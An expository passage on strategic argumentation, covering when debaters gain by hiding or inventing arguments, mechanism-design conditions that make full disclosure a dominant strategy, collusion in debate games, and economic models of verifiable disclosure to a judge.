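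When players borrow rules from their opponents, the result holds only if nothing they borrow conflicts with their own beliefs. Suppose a player believes that p is false, has heard the opponent assert p, and holds a rule that p excludes s. When the opponent relies on s, the player can reply "p, and therefore not s". This reply contains no default assumption, and the definition of a counterclaim allows it, but the player believes its premise is false. Cross-examiners do this when they argue from a witness's story without believing it.

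Sakama's other result is that an honest player wins if its rules strictly include the opponent's. The reasoning is easiest to follow when those rules have a single answer set:

1. The better-informed player makes a credible claim, and the opponent defeats it with an argument Y.
2. Y uses only the opponent's own rules and rules it heard from the player, so the player holds every rule in Y.
3. Y reaches some conclusion that the player does not believe, because it contradicts either the credible claim or an assumption behind it.
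4. A player who holds all the rules in Y and still does not believe its conclusion must know that one of Y's assumptions is false. Y assumes, say, that nothing shows m, and the player can show m.
5. The player replies with its argument for m, which is also credible.

The same steps work after every attack, so the better-informed player always has an honest answer. For example, if Bob claims the bank will fail and Charles mentions the minister's promise, Bob can answer by citing the state's finances.

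Step 5 can fail when there are several answer sets. Suppose a player claims that a room is dark because the lamp is off. The opponent says that the lamp is on, since nothing shows that the switch or the fuse is broken. The player knows that exactly one of them is broken but not which. "The switch is broken" holds in one answer set and "the fuse is broken" in the other, so neither reply is credible. The honest player therefore has no answer, even though the opponent knows strictly less.

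The better-informed player also has to believe what it is arguing for. If Alex opens with A and Bob knows more but agrees with him, an honest Bob has to pass, and Alex wins. A player may also have a winning reply and fail to find it. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) shows that choosing what to play at a given turn belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is always fast.

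More important for a designer, the result does not cover debates in which each side knows something the other does not. This is the usual situation in court. Governatori and colleagues point out that both parties there know the law but each has its own information about the facts. In Sakama's trial, the defence knows that it was dark and the prosecutor knows that the light was broken. The prosecutor loses by being honest but wins by claiming that the light was shining, unless the defence has found out that it was broken.

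Honest play can also lead to a result that conflicts with the players' pooled knowledge. Suppose the foreign loan is real and Alex knows about it, but he has never heard of the minister's promise. Bob knows A, B and C but not the loan. Alex claims that the bank will fail. Bob thinks the state can't afford a rescue, so he agrees and passes, and Alex sees no reason to mention the loan. A is *in* in the public framework but *out* in the pool. If Bob had dishonestly used the minister's promise as a bluff, Alex would have had no answer and A would have ended up *out*, matching the pool.

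### A simulation of honest and dishonest players

Kokusho and Takahashi used a computer to test the effect of dishonesty. They generated tree-shaped frameworks with the disputed claim at the root. Each framework had fewer than 20 arguments, with at most three attackers per argument and five to seven arguments without attackers. They based these limits on real discussions of a social issue. One player, the persuader, tried to get the claim accepted. The other, the listener, had no goal and made any move the rules allowed. Either could accuse the other of hiding a counterargument, and a player who could not immediately answer the accusation lost.

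They distributed knowledge in four ways. "Half" means about half of the arguments and attacks in the tree.

| Type | Persuader knows | Listener knows | Persuader's opponent model | Listener's opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | everything | half | half | empty |
| II | half | everything | empty | half |
| III | everything | half | empty | half |
| IV | half | everything | half | empty |

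For each type, they used five trees with ten starting positions each, giving 50 cases. They ran every possible dialogue in each case and counted the case for the persuader if it won at least as many dialogues as it lost. They did this for seven combinations of honesty and passing, four as persuasion dialogues and three as debate games. Honest players made only honest moves, while dishonest players could also make dishonest ones. Free passing let players pass at any time, and restricted passing let them pass only when they had no other move.

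The figures for persuasion dialogues are the percentage of cases that went to the persuader:

| Honesty and passing | Type I | Type II | Type III | Type IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Both dishonest, free passing | 36 | 40 | 62 | 40 |
| (b) Honest persuader, dishonest listener, free passing | 32 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| (c) Dishonest persuader, honest listener, free passing | 36 | 40 | 62 | 40 |
| (d) Both dishonest, restricted passing | 36 | 40 | 50 | 64 |

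The persuader succeeded only slightly less often when honest. Rows (a) and (b) differ by two cases out of 50 in Type I, one in Type III and none elsewhere, or three cases in 200. The listener's honesty did not affect any figure. Kokusho and Takahashi say that dishonest arguments affect the chance of success, but also that they found no significant difference between honesty and dishonesty, and the table supports the second statement better. They also report no significant difference between the two ways of passing, which is harder to accept because, with restricted passing, the persuader succeeded in six fewer cases in Type III and twelve more in Type IV.

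In the debate games both players could be dishonest. The persuader passed as soon as the listener did, and otherwise only when it had no other move. The listener's passing varied:

| Listener's passing | Type I | Type II | Type III | Type IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (e) Restricted passing, continues after the persuader passes | 34 | 22 | 58 | 16 |
| (f) Restricted passing, but passes when the persuader does | 34 | 22 | 58 | 44 |
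| (g) Free passing, and passes when the persuader does | 68 | 24 | 62 | 32 |

In Type I, the persuader's share doubled when the listener could pass freely. A listener who passes early ends the debate while the claim is still *in*. In Type IV, where the listener knows everything, the persuader won 8 of 50 cases against a listener who kept going and 22 against one who stopped when the persuader did. A designer should therefore fix the rules on passing before interpreting a difference between honest and dishonest players.

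Kokusho and Takahashi also looked at two Type I cases in which an honest persuader lost every dialogue, but a dishonest one could sometimes win by exposing the listener's dishonesty. They explain that a player who can use more arguments has more chances to expose the other. Such wins were rare under free passing. One of these cases had 22, about 2 per cent of all the dialogues. With restricted passing in a debate game, there were 12 such wins, but they made up 25 per cent of the dialogues, mainly because far fewer dialogues were possible.

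They could not predict the results from the starting frameworks. They had expected a persuader to do better with an opponent model, but it did worse in Type I, with a model, than in Type III, without one. They attributed this to differences in the listeners' frameworks, so comparing the types does not isolate the effect of the opponent model. The trees contained no cycles, and so no stalemates. Because the figures give equal weight to every possible dialogue, including those a competent player would avoid, they show how often a dishonest move happens to help, but not what a skilled liar could achieve.

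### When a bluff pays

A player deciding whether to bluff needs the odds in its own case. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a bluff gains 1 if nobody answers it and loses 3 if someone exposes it, while silence gives 0. If the chance of exposure is q, the expected gain is

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 3 = 1 − 4q.

The bluff's expected value is positive when q is below one quarter. In general, for a gain G and a loss L, it is positive when q is below G / (G + L), so with a gain of 1, raising the loss from 3 to 9 lowers the limit from one quarter to one tenth.

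The chance of exposure is the chance that an opponent both knows a counterargument and uses it. If the prosecutor thinks there is an even chance that the defence knows about the broken light, and an even chance that it would bring this up if it did, q is one quarter and he gains nothing on average by bluffing. Exposure is more likely with more opponents. If three opponents each independently have a 10 per cent chance of exposing a bluff, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, which is just enough to deter it.

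For a player who will lose the debate by passing, silence might be worth −1 rather than 0. Bluffing is then the better choice when 1 − 4q is greater than −1, so the limit on q rises to one half. If being caught is no worse than losing the debate, this player should bluff whenever there is any chance of getting away with it. Kokusho and Takahashi's rules have this weakness, because a player caught hiding something just loses the debate. To deter a losing player, a designer has to make being caught worse than an ordinary defeat.

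### Delay and hidden motives

Players can also keep an argument out of the public framework by using up the time. If Charles mentions the minister's promise just before the debate closes, Bob cannot answer with the state's finances, and A is *out*. The result is the same as if Bob had hidden C, although he wanted to say it. With a fixed deadline, the player who makes the last move in a chain wins, so both have a reason to time their moves.

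Dunne and Bench-Capon studied how long such disputes can last. In their game, a defender and a challenger each answer the other's latest argument. A challenger who cannot attack the latest argument can attack an earlier one, and a defender whose position fails can withdraw it and start again. The game tests whether the claim belongs to at least one position that can answer every attack on it, which is a more generous standard than the grounded labelling. The challenger may not reuse arguments that the defender has already dealt with, since these could only prolong the dispute.

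Without a deadline, delay cannot change the outcome of this game. Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that all completed disputes over the same claim in the same framework end the same way, however well or badly the players choose their moves. But some disputes take much longer than others. In one of their examples, the defender can answer an attack in two ways. The better answer settles the dispute in four moves, while the other takes eight because it conflicts with an argument the defender needs later, so the defender has to start again. A player who wanted to waste time could choose the worse answer on purpose, and a judge would find it hard to tell this from a mistake.

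Delaying moves can make an indefensible claim take much longer to defeat. Dunne and Bench-Capon show that their game, when used to prove logical formulas, is no more powerful than a proof system known to need extremely long proofs for some formulas. The defender of a hopeless claim may therefore hold out past any practical deadline. If the rules count the claim as standing until the challenger has finished, the defender will win such a debate by delaying, so the designer should decide in advance who loses when time runs out.

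A player's motive may also be missing from the public framework. In *Suspicion of Hidden Agenda in Persuasive Argument*, Dunne (2006) considers someone who urges another person to act but gives reasons other than the real ones, because that person would refuse if they knew the purpose. He examines how the listener can assess a proposal that may have a damaging motive.

The comparison procedure can handle a hidden motive if the judge adds it to the pool as an argument. Suppose a manager proposes moving the office because rents are lower elsewhere, which is true. If she privately expects half the staff to resign and wants them to, that is an argument against the move for anyone who wants to keep those staff. The proposal is then *in* under the public framework and *out* under the pool. If her only private reason is that the new office is closer to her home, nothing attacks the argument about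 rents, and the proposal is *in* under both.

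## Choosing rules that reward honesty

A judge can detect a hidden argument by comparing the pooled framework with the public one, but only after the debate and only with access to what the players knew. Rules that give players no reason to hide anything would be better. Finding such rules is the subject of *mechanism design*, a branch of game theory. Game theorists usually take the rules as given and predict what self-interested players will do, whereas mechanism designers start from the behaviour they want and look for rules that produce it.

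*Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) brought this approach to argumentation frameworks. In its model, each player privately holds a set of arguments it can put forward, and the players agree on which arguments attack which. The players reveal arguments simultaneously, each choosing any part of its set. The judge pools the revealed arguments and computes the grounded labelling. The designer wants the same result the judge would reach if every player revealed everything. The rules are strategy-proof if full revelation is a dominant strategy for every player, meaning that no other choice would serve the player better, whatever the others do.

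In this model a player is dishonest if it leaves something out or makes something up. This differs from the label test, which a player can fail by revealing everything it knows. If Bob reveals everything he knows about the bank, he puts forward the minister's promise (B), which he rejects. But he also puts forward the state's debts (C), so B misleads nobody.

Real debaters usually take turns, but the model still applies to them because of a theorem called the *revelation principle*. Suppose some turn-taking protocol gave every player a dominant strategy and always produced the result the pool supports. A judge could then collect the players' arguments and carry out those strategies for them, and nobody would gain by handing over less. So if players gain by hiding arguments when they all reveal at once, no order of speaking can fix this. The designer has to restrict who holds which arguments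 or change what the players want.

### Soccer or ballet

In *Argumentation and Game Theory*, Rahwan and Larson (2009) give the example of a couple choosing how to spend the day. Brian can propose soccer and Alice can propose ballet. They have time for only one, so the proposals attack each other. Alice and Brian each also have an objection that no other argument attacks. Alice can say that she is too sick to be outdoors, which attacks soccer. Brian can say that his ex-wife will be at the ballet, which attacks ballet because Alice cannot stand her.

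Each player gets 2 for its favourite activity, 1 for the other and 0 for staying at home. Each cell of the table lists Alice's payoff first.

| Alice reveals | Brian: nothing | Brian: soccer | Brian: ex-wife | Brian: soccer and ex-wife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| ballet | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| sick | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| ballet and sick | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

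If both reveal everything, the two objections defeat the two proposals and the couple stay at home. Either of them could do better by withholding an objection, so full revelation is not even a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

Rahwan and Larson list four equilibria in which the players do not randomise. In two of them, Alice reveals both her arguments, Brian reveals soccer or nothing, and they go to the ballet. In the other two, Brian reveals both his arguments, Alice reveals ballet or nothing, and they go to the soccer. The table contains a fifth equilibrium, in which each player states only an objection. They stay at home, and neither can change that alone. This equilibrium is unlikely, because a player who adds a proposal to the objection never does worse and sometimes does better.

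The result becomes predictable if the players take turns, put forward one argument at a time and may not speak again after passing. Suppose Alice goes first. If she proposes ballet, Brian mentions his ex-wife, and Alice's best move is then to pass and let him propose soccer. She should therefore open by saying that she is sick. Mentioning his ex-wife would now keep them both at home, so Brian says nothing about her, and Alice proposes ballet. If Brian goes first, he can do the same to her. Whoever speaks first gets their preferred activity while the other player hides an objection, so a designer who decides which side opens this kind of debate in effect chooses the winner.

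### Conditions under which hiding does not pay

The bank example shows a simpler reason to hide an argument. In the chain D → C → B → A, A is the claim that the bank will fail and D is the foreign lender's offer. This time Alex holds A and D, Charles holds B, and Bob holds C. As before, A is *out* if everyone reveals everything and *in* if D stays hidden, so Alex gains by hiding D. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé use the same chain, with abstract arguments, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* to show that the grounded labelling is not strategy-proof in general.

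Argument D weakens A without attacking it directly, because D removes the answer to B. One argument *indirectly attacks* another if a path with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second, and *indirectly defends* it if the number is even and not zero. D is three attacks away from A, so it indirectly attacks A.

Each condition below, if it holds for every player, is enough to make full revelation a dominant strategy. A *focal argument* is the single argument a player wants accepted. The paths in these conditions may run through any argument in the framework, whoever holds it.

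| What each player wants | What it may do | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| As many of its own arguments *in* as possible | hide | None of its arguments indirectly attacks another of its own |
| Its focal argument *in* | hide | None of its arguments indirectly attacks its focal argument |
| Its focal argument *in* | hide or invent | The same, and no argument outside its own set indirectly defends its focal argument |

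Both conditions for hiding rest on one lemma: adding an argument N to a framework can stop an argument X from being *in* only if N indirectly attacks X. Rahwan and Larson left out the proof for lack of space, but the reasoning is short:

1. Suppose X was *in* before someone added N, and no longer is. Then X now has an attacker that is not *out*.
2. If that attacker is N, the path from N to X is one attack long.
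3. Otherwise the attacker was *out* before, because some argument Y that was *in* attacked it. It is no longer *out*, so Y is no longer *in*.
4. The labelling procedure marked Y before it marked X. Repeating the steps with Y in place of X therefore has to end, and it ends at an argument that N attacks directly.
5. Each repetition adds two attacks to the path, so the number of attacks from N to X is odd.

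A player with a focal argument who has revealed only some of its arguments can add the rest one at a time. None of them indirectly attacks the focal argument, so if that argument was *in* before, it stays *in*, and the player never loses by revealing more. The same reasoning works for a player who counts accepted arguments, but the condition must hold for all of that player's arguments, not just one.

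Players might want as many of their arguments accepted as possible because they lose face when a judge rejects one, as Rahwan and Larson suggest of politicians. In the four-argument chain, such a player gains nothing by hiding an argument. Hiding D saves A but gives up D, so Alex has one argument *in* either way. But if B also attacks a second argument of his, hiding D saves both that argument and A, and he has two arguments *in* instead of one.

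The 2008 paper claimed that its condition was necessary as well as sufficient. Its proof showed only that one particular graph that broke the condition was not strategy-proof, and a 2009 chapter by the same authors contains a counterexample. In the bank example, suppose Alex also knows that parliament has refused to approve any rescue, which keeps B *out* whether or not he mentions the lender. D still indirectly attacks A, but Alex gains nothing by hiding it.

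Some conditions are both necessary and sufficient. For focal arguments, Rahwan and colleagues require that if a player's focal argument fails when the player reveals everything, it also fails when the player reveals any smaller set, whatever the others reveal. This nearly restates strategy-proofness, and they admit that the condition is difficult to apply.

These results cover players who want something accepted, but the second player in a debate may only want a claim rejected. The lemma has a counterpart for this case, with a similar proof. Adding an argument can bring a claim *in* only if the argument indirectly defends the claim. An opponent therefore has no reason to hide anything if none of its arguments indirectly defends the claim it opposes. Bob does not meet this condition if he is told to argue that the bank will survive, because C defends A by attacking B.

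Players' preferences matter as much as the graph. Alice and Brian satisfy both graph conditions for hiding, since neither has an argument that indirectly attacks another of their own. If Alice cared only about getting to the ballet, she could safely reveal everything. She has reason to hide her illness only because she prefers soccer to staying at home. Neither condition accounts for a player who would settle for the other side's proposal.

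In practice, few well-informed players meet the condition for focal arguments, which holds only for players with nothing worth hiding. Suppose Bob knows A, B and C and wants A accepted. B attacks A directly. Bob can reveal C to answer B, but if someone else reveals the foreign loan, C goes *out* and B defeats A. Bob would have done better to hide B and hope that nobody else knew about it. A judge most needs full disclosure from people who know both sides of a question, and they are the most likely to break the condition.

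A player can check the condition without knowing what the others hold. It only needs to be sure that no possible chain of arguments could link one of its own to its focal argument by an odd number of attacks. To check the condition, a designer would need to know each player's private set of arguments. A designer who hands out the arguments can give each player only those that cannot hurt its own side, but someone else must then hold the rest, or the judge will not hear them.

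### Invented arguments

Rahwan and Larson ruled out invented arguments by assuming a verifier who can tell whether a player could really make a given argument, and who removes anyone caught making one up. They compared this to a court that discredits all the evidence of a witness who commits perjury. They expected players hiding arguments to be the harder problem, because hiding is almost impossible to detect.

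Without a verifier, a player may gain by lying even if it has nothing to hide. Suppose Alex holds only A and Charles holds only B. If both reveal their arguments, B defeats A. But if Alex also announces C, that the state's debts are too large to cover the bank's, though he knows nothing about them, the public framework becomes C → B → A and he wins. C is outside his set and indirectly defends A, so this graph breaks the last condition in the table.

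The proof that the condition is sufficient compares a lie with full revelation. The player holds every argument that could help its focal argument by indirectly defending it, and none that could hurt it by indirectly attacking it. Revealing everything therefore adds all the possible help to the framework and nothing harmful. A lie can only leave out some of that help or add arguments that are harmful or irrelevant. So if the focal argument is *in* after the lie, it would also have been *in* after full revelation.

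Rahwan and colleagues prove the result differently, by following the attacks backwards from a failed focal argument and assuming that they must reach an unattacked argument. This can fail when attacks form a cycle, as when two arguments attack each other. The comparison above does not depend on that assumption, so the theorem holds for cycles too.

This condition is much harder to meet than the ones for hiding, because the player must already hold every answer anyone could think of to every attack another player might make. A debater with some imagination can nearly always think of another answer, so a designer who cannot check whether arguments are genuine should not expect the grounded labelling to discourage invention. These results also don't cover players who want as many arguments accepted as possible and are free to invent, since Rahwan and Larson analysed only hiding for such players.

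### Paying players to object

Fan and Toni (2016), in *On the Interplay between Games, Argumentation and Dialogues*, put no restriction on the graph and change the payoffs instead. In their example, a husband and wife are planning a dinner party. He will buy meat or fish, and she will buy red or white wine. Neither knows how much the other values each combination. The husband's payoff comes first:

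| | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Fish | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Each dialogue tests one combination. In one version, the claim is that the combination is the best possible for both players. Either player can defeat the claim by stating a preference for something else. A player can therefore cheat by hiding a preference it has or by stating one it does not have.

If the claim survives, each player receives its own payoff from the combination. If the claim fails, each receives an *honesty reward*, which equals the second-highest value among its payoffs. Fan and Toni took the idea from Vickrey auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

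Honesty is a dominant strategy here. A player for whom the combination really is the best gets more if the claim survives than if it fails, so it has no reason to invent an objection. For any other player, the combination is worth at most the second-highest payoff. That player gets at least as much if the claim fails, so it has no reason to hide its objection.

Whether players are honest depends on the size of the reward. Suppose the claim is that meat and red wine are best for both spouses. The wife gets 1 from that dinner but prefers fish and white wine, which would give her 2. Her honesty reward is 1, so she loses nothing by objecting. If the reward were only 0.5, she would hide her preference and take the 1. Fan and Toni prove that honesty is never dominant in this game if the reward is below the second-highest payoff. A reward above the highest payoff also fails, because players would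 object to everything, but any reward between the two payoffs works.

An honest player in this system discloses all the information relevant to the claim but nothing more. The wife has to say that she prefers another dinner, but not by how much. In a second version, the claim is that the combination is a Nash equilibrium, and the reward is the second-highest payoff the player could get given the other player's choice.

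The reward is difficult to use in practice for two reasons. First, it depends on payoffs that are private in the model. Whoever rewards the wife has to know that her second-highest payoff is 1, and she may have a reason to lie if they ask her. Second, finding every equilibrium takes one dialogue for each combination, and Fan and Toni assume that a player's total payoff is the sum of what it receives in all of them. But the couple will hold only one dinner. Both meat with red wine and fish with white wine are equilibria. If the couple intend to hold whichever dinner is found to be an equilibrium, the wife can falsely claim that she would rather have white wine with meat. This eliminates the first equilibrium and leaves fish with white wine, her favourite, so honesty is no longer a dominant strategy.

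A debate designer can still use the basic idea. Players hide objections because they lose something by raising them, so a reward for a defeated claim has to make up for that loss without making players want every claim to fail.

### How hard it is to choose a move

Strategy-proof rules would also spare players much calculation, since they could reveal everything. Under other rules, a player must work out which arguments to use. Governatori and colleagues study this problem in a turn-taking game between a proponent, who wants a claim accepted, and an opponent. On each turn, a player may put forward any number of its private arguments, but the move must leave the claim in the state that player wants. A player with no such move loses.

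Under the grounded labelling, deciding whether a winning reply of this kind exists is *NP-complete*. A player can quickly check a given set of arguments by adding it to the public framework and working out the labels, but no known method always finds a suitable set quickly. A player with 20 private arguments has about a million possible sets, and one with 60 has more than a billion billion.

The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a debate. The puzzle lists conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the aim is to make each letter true or false so that every condition holds. In the debate, the player may assert each letter or its denial, but asserting both cancels them out. Publicly known rules establish a condition if any one of its parts holds, and the disputed claim if all the conditions hold. The player has a winning move exactly when the puzzle has a solution,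 so a method that was always fast for debates would also always be fast for these puzzles. Decades of research have not produced such a method for the puzzles.

This result concerns the worst case. A computer can search all the possible moves in a small debate, and large debates may have a structure that makes good moves easy to find. The choice of labelling also affects how hard a debate is to judge. The judge can always apply the grounded labelling quickly. But if the judge requires the claim to be in every *preferred extension* (a set accepted under a complete labelling and not contained in any larger such set), no known method always checks even a finished debate quickly.

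The burden of proof also affects how much players reveal. Governatori and colleagues describe a case in which the opponent has two reasons against a claim. One is about as strong as the proponent's reason for it. The other is stronger, but relies on a fact that the proponent could use in an even stronger argument. If the opponent only has to stop the proponent from establishing the claim, it can use the equal reason, create a stalemate and win without mentioning the fact. If it has to establish the opposite of the claim, it must use the stronger reason, and the proponent then uses the fact to win. Requiring both sides to prove something can therefore bring out information that would otherwise stay private.

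### Losing on purpose

All the rules so far assume that players want to win, but a lawyer or software agent debating for a client may have other interests. Governatori and colleagues distinguish two kinds of corruption. In *espionage*, a player learns the other side's private arguments. In *collusion*, one player persuades the other to let it win.

The easiest way to lose on purpose is to pass while holding a winning reply. The game's rules forbid this, but nobody can enforce them without knowing the player's private arguments. An inspector who later obtains those arguments can find the unused reply, so careful colluders arrange a defeat that looks forced.

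In the bank example, Alex claims that the bank will fail (A) and knows about the state's debts (C). His opponent Charles knows about the minister's promise (B) and the foreign lender's offer (D). Charles also knows that the minister has ruled out foreign loans (E), which attacks D. If Charles is loyal to his client, the debate goes A, B, C, D, and Charles wins because Alex has no answer to D.

Now suppose that Alex has bribed Charles. When Charles mentions the minister's promise, he adds that the minister has ruled out foreign loans. This ordinary-sounding detail puts E into the public framework. Alex answers with C. Charles still holds D, but E already defeats it, so D would not change the result. He concedes, and an inspector who checks his remaining arguments will find no winning reply.

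Governatori and colleagues give this example with abstract arguments. (Their explanation says that the argument corresponding to B defeats D. But B is present in both versions of the debate, so only the extra argument can account for the different result.)

Comparing the pooled and public frameworks would not expose this collusion. In the pool, E is *in*, D is *out*, C is *in*, B is *out* and A is *in*. The corrupt debate therefore ends with the label that the players' combined knowledge supports, while the loyal debate ends with the opposite label because Charles hides E. The comparison would cast suspicion on the loyal debate and clear the corrupt one, because it tests whether the result was right and not whether each player served its client.

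A limit of one argument per turn would block the trick. Charles could not add E to B, and he could not play E by itself because that would not change the label of A. But such a limit can leave a loyal player without a legal reply, as described earlier. Forbidding any argument that a move does not need would also stop Charles from adding E, but it would discourage the full revelation that a mechanism designer wants.

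The computation that collusion requires may offer some protection against it. Governatori and colleagues borrow this idea from research on elections, where someone who wants to manipulate a vote may give up if it takes too long to work out how. They call a debate game *resistant* to collusion if disguising a deliberate defeat takes more computation than playing honestly. An honest player needs only one good move at a time, but colluders who expect an inspection need a whole series of legal moves that ends with the loser having no reply. To confirm that a planned ending is safe, they have to rule out every possible combination of the loser's remaining arguments. In the worst case this seems harder than honest play under the grounded labelling, but it will not deter anyone in a short debate like the one between Alex and Charles, who only have to notice what E does to D.

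Auditing has the same difficulty. Suppose the players deposit their private arguments with an auditor before the debate. The auditor can quickly check that each move had the required effect on the claim and that each player used only arguments it had deposited or could have derived from what others said. If a player conceded too early, one winning reply from its deposit proves it. But to certify that the player had no winning reply, the auditor has to rule out every possible combination of arguments, which is as hard as finding a move in the first place.

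Even a proven mistake does not show that the player was corrupt, because good moves can be hard to find and an honest player may overlook one. In the bank debate, the auditor could work out that Charles would have won if he had not mentioned E, but Charles could answer that he did not know Alex had C. If players submit their lists only after the debate, a corrupt player who passed despite having a winning reply can leave it off the list.

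## Judging a debate in which only true things are said

Strategy-proof rules would remove a player's reason to hide facts, but few debates meet the conditions for them. Economists have also studied debates in which players may hide what they like and the judge draws conclusions from what they leave out. Their models rule out lies, usually because the judge can check whatever a player shows. Concealment is the only dishonest move left, and it often fails against a judge who knows what the players are informed about.

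### Why silence gives a player away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many there are. He may state the number, say that there are "at least" so many, or say nothing, but he may not lie.

Suppose every number is equally likely, and buyers start by treating an unlabelled box as an average one:

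1. Buyers expect 50 apples in an unlabelled box, so every seller with more than 50 gains by stating the number.
2. Unlabelled boxes now hold 0 to 50 apples, and buyers expect 25. Every seller with more than 25 now states the number too.
3. The expected number falls to 12.5, then to 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, until only the empty boxes have no label.

Buyers who have thought this through assume that a silent seller's box is empty. They also take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven". The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague. Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, although such a seller has the strongest motive to mislead.

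Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman with several pieces of data on his product. He can report or withhold each one but cannot misreport it. If the buyer always acts on what a report implies, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. (Milgrom sets aside a less plausible equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman doesn't bother to say anything useful.)

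A judge can reason like this only if the judge knows that the player has the information and which conclusion the player wants. The player must also be able to show a fact without giving anything up, and the judge must be able to check it. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

In the bank example, suppose Bob is arguing that Hortis will survive, and the judge knows Bob has studied the state's finances. If Bob says nothing about them, the judge can conclude they are bad. If the judge doesn't know whether Bob has looked at them, his silence is much weaker evidence.

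The judge also needs time to hear everything. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* results. The salesman shows the *k* best, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. Suppose a product has five independent test scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and there is time for two. The salesman shows a 9 and an 8. The buyer knows that the other three are at most 8, expects 4 for each, and estimates the average of all five at 5.8. That estimate is right on average, so the buyer isn't fooled. But the buyer still loses information, because the estimate is the same whether the hidden scores are all 7, for a true average of 7.6, or all 1, for a true average of 4.

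### What an opponent adds

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competition between interested parties brings out the truth when they can supply verifiable information to a judge. If the judge is sophisticated and knows what matters and what the parties want, competition may be unnecessary, because a single party's silence already reveals that it is hiding something. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed judge. But it can reduce or even remove the judge's need for knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the judge is trying to promote the parties' own welfare.

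Opposition between the parties helps a judge who believes whatever the presented evidence suggests. Suppose such a judge has to set damages, and both parties hold all the records, which together support an award of 60. If the judge is about to award 80, the defendant can lower the award to 60 by producing every record, and if the judge is about to award 40, the claimant can raise it to 60 the same way. Any award other than 60 gives one party a reason to produce the records, so the judge reaches the right figure without asking why anyone withheld evidence.

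This argument holds only if both parties know everything and can show all of it, and if one of them would gain from revealing what the other is hiding. Two construction firms may compete for a contract to build a dam, but neither wants to tell the government that the valley is prone to earthquakes. A naive government would hear about the firms' relative merits and nothing about whether to build the dam. A designer should therefore make sure that each conclusion the judge might need to reach would benefit at least one debater.

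### When the judge does not know what evidence exists

Silence is much less revealing if the player might have nothing to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test of a product is occasionally inconclusive. He reports the result when it shows high quality and keeps quiet when it shows low quality, so the buyer can't tell whether a silent seller got a bad result or an inconclusive one.

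A player gains more by hiding bad news when the judge expects the player to know less. Suppose half of all products are good, and the test is inconclusive in a share *i* of cases, whatever the quality. Good products with inconclusive tests make up *i*/2 of all cases, and silent sellers make up (1 + *i*)/2, so the chance that a silent seller has a good product is *i*/(1 + *i*). That chance is zero if the test is always conclusive, as in Grossman's example, one in six if it is inconclusive 20 per cent of the time, and one in three if it is inconclusive 50 per cent of the time.

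An opponent also helps here. Suppose a rival who wants the buyer to reject the product runs an independent test, which also fails 20 per cent of the time. The seller reports only good results and the rival only bad ones. The buyer hears nothing in only 20 per cent of cases, compared with 60 per cent when the seller is alone. When both are silent, the product is equally likely to be good or bad.

If the rival's test fails 60 per cent of the time instead, silence from both lowers the chance that the product is good to one in four. The seller was more likely to know the answer, so the silence counts against him. A judge should therefore expect more evidence from the player with better access to it. To do this, the judge needs some idea of how likely each side was to find evidence. A judge who has never thought of a particular kind of evidence also cannot notice that it is missing.

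Adding players can leave the judge worse off if disclosing evidence is costly, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. An informed player expects the others' evidence to move the judge towards the truth anyway, so disclosing its own evidence gains it less and may not be worth the cost. If hiding evidence is costly instead, adding players leads them to disclose more, because hiding gains them less. A designer who wants several experts to check one another should therefore keep the cost of submitting evidence low.

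### Five aspects and two arguments

Time limits are common in debates and change how a judge should interpret a reply. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) looked for the best rules for a debate with room for only two facts. In their model, a case has five aspects, each of which supports one of two debaters, and the right decision is for the debater with at least three. All 2⁵ = 32 possible cases count equally. Both debaters know all five aspects, but the judge knows none. Debaters cannot lie, and each can show only aspects that support its own side.

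A rule specifies who may speak and which facts win. Glazer and Rubinstein measured each rule by the number of cases it decides wrongly.

| Procedure | Fewest cases wrong, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater shows two aspects | 4 |
| Both debaters show one aspect at the same time | 5 |
| One debater shows an aspect, then the other replies with one | 3 |

With a single speaker, the rule that any two favourable aspects win gives the wrong result in the ten cases where the speaker has exactly two. The best rule puts aspects 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in another, and requires both aspects to come from the same group. A speaker with three or more favourable aspects always has two in one group, so never loses unfairly. The speaker wins unfairly in only four cases, when exactly two aspects are favourable and both are in the same group.

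When the debaters take turns, call them the opener and the responder. The following rule makes three mistakes:

| Opener shows | Responder wins by showing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If only aspects 1 and 2 support the opener, the opener should lose but wins by showing aspect 1, because the responder doesn't have the one reply that would beat it. The same happens if only aspects 3 and 4 support the opener. If aspects 1, 3 and 5 support the opener, the responder can answer whichever one the opener shows, so the opener loses when it should win.

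No rule for this procedure can do better. To win with a given opening, the opener must hold that aspect and every aspect that would answer it. A rule is therefore a list of at most five winning sets:

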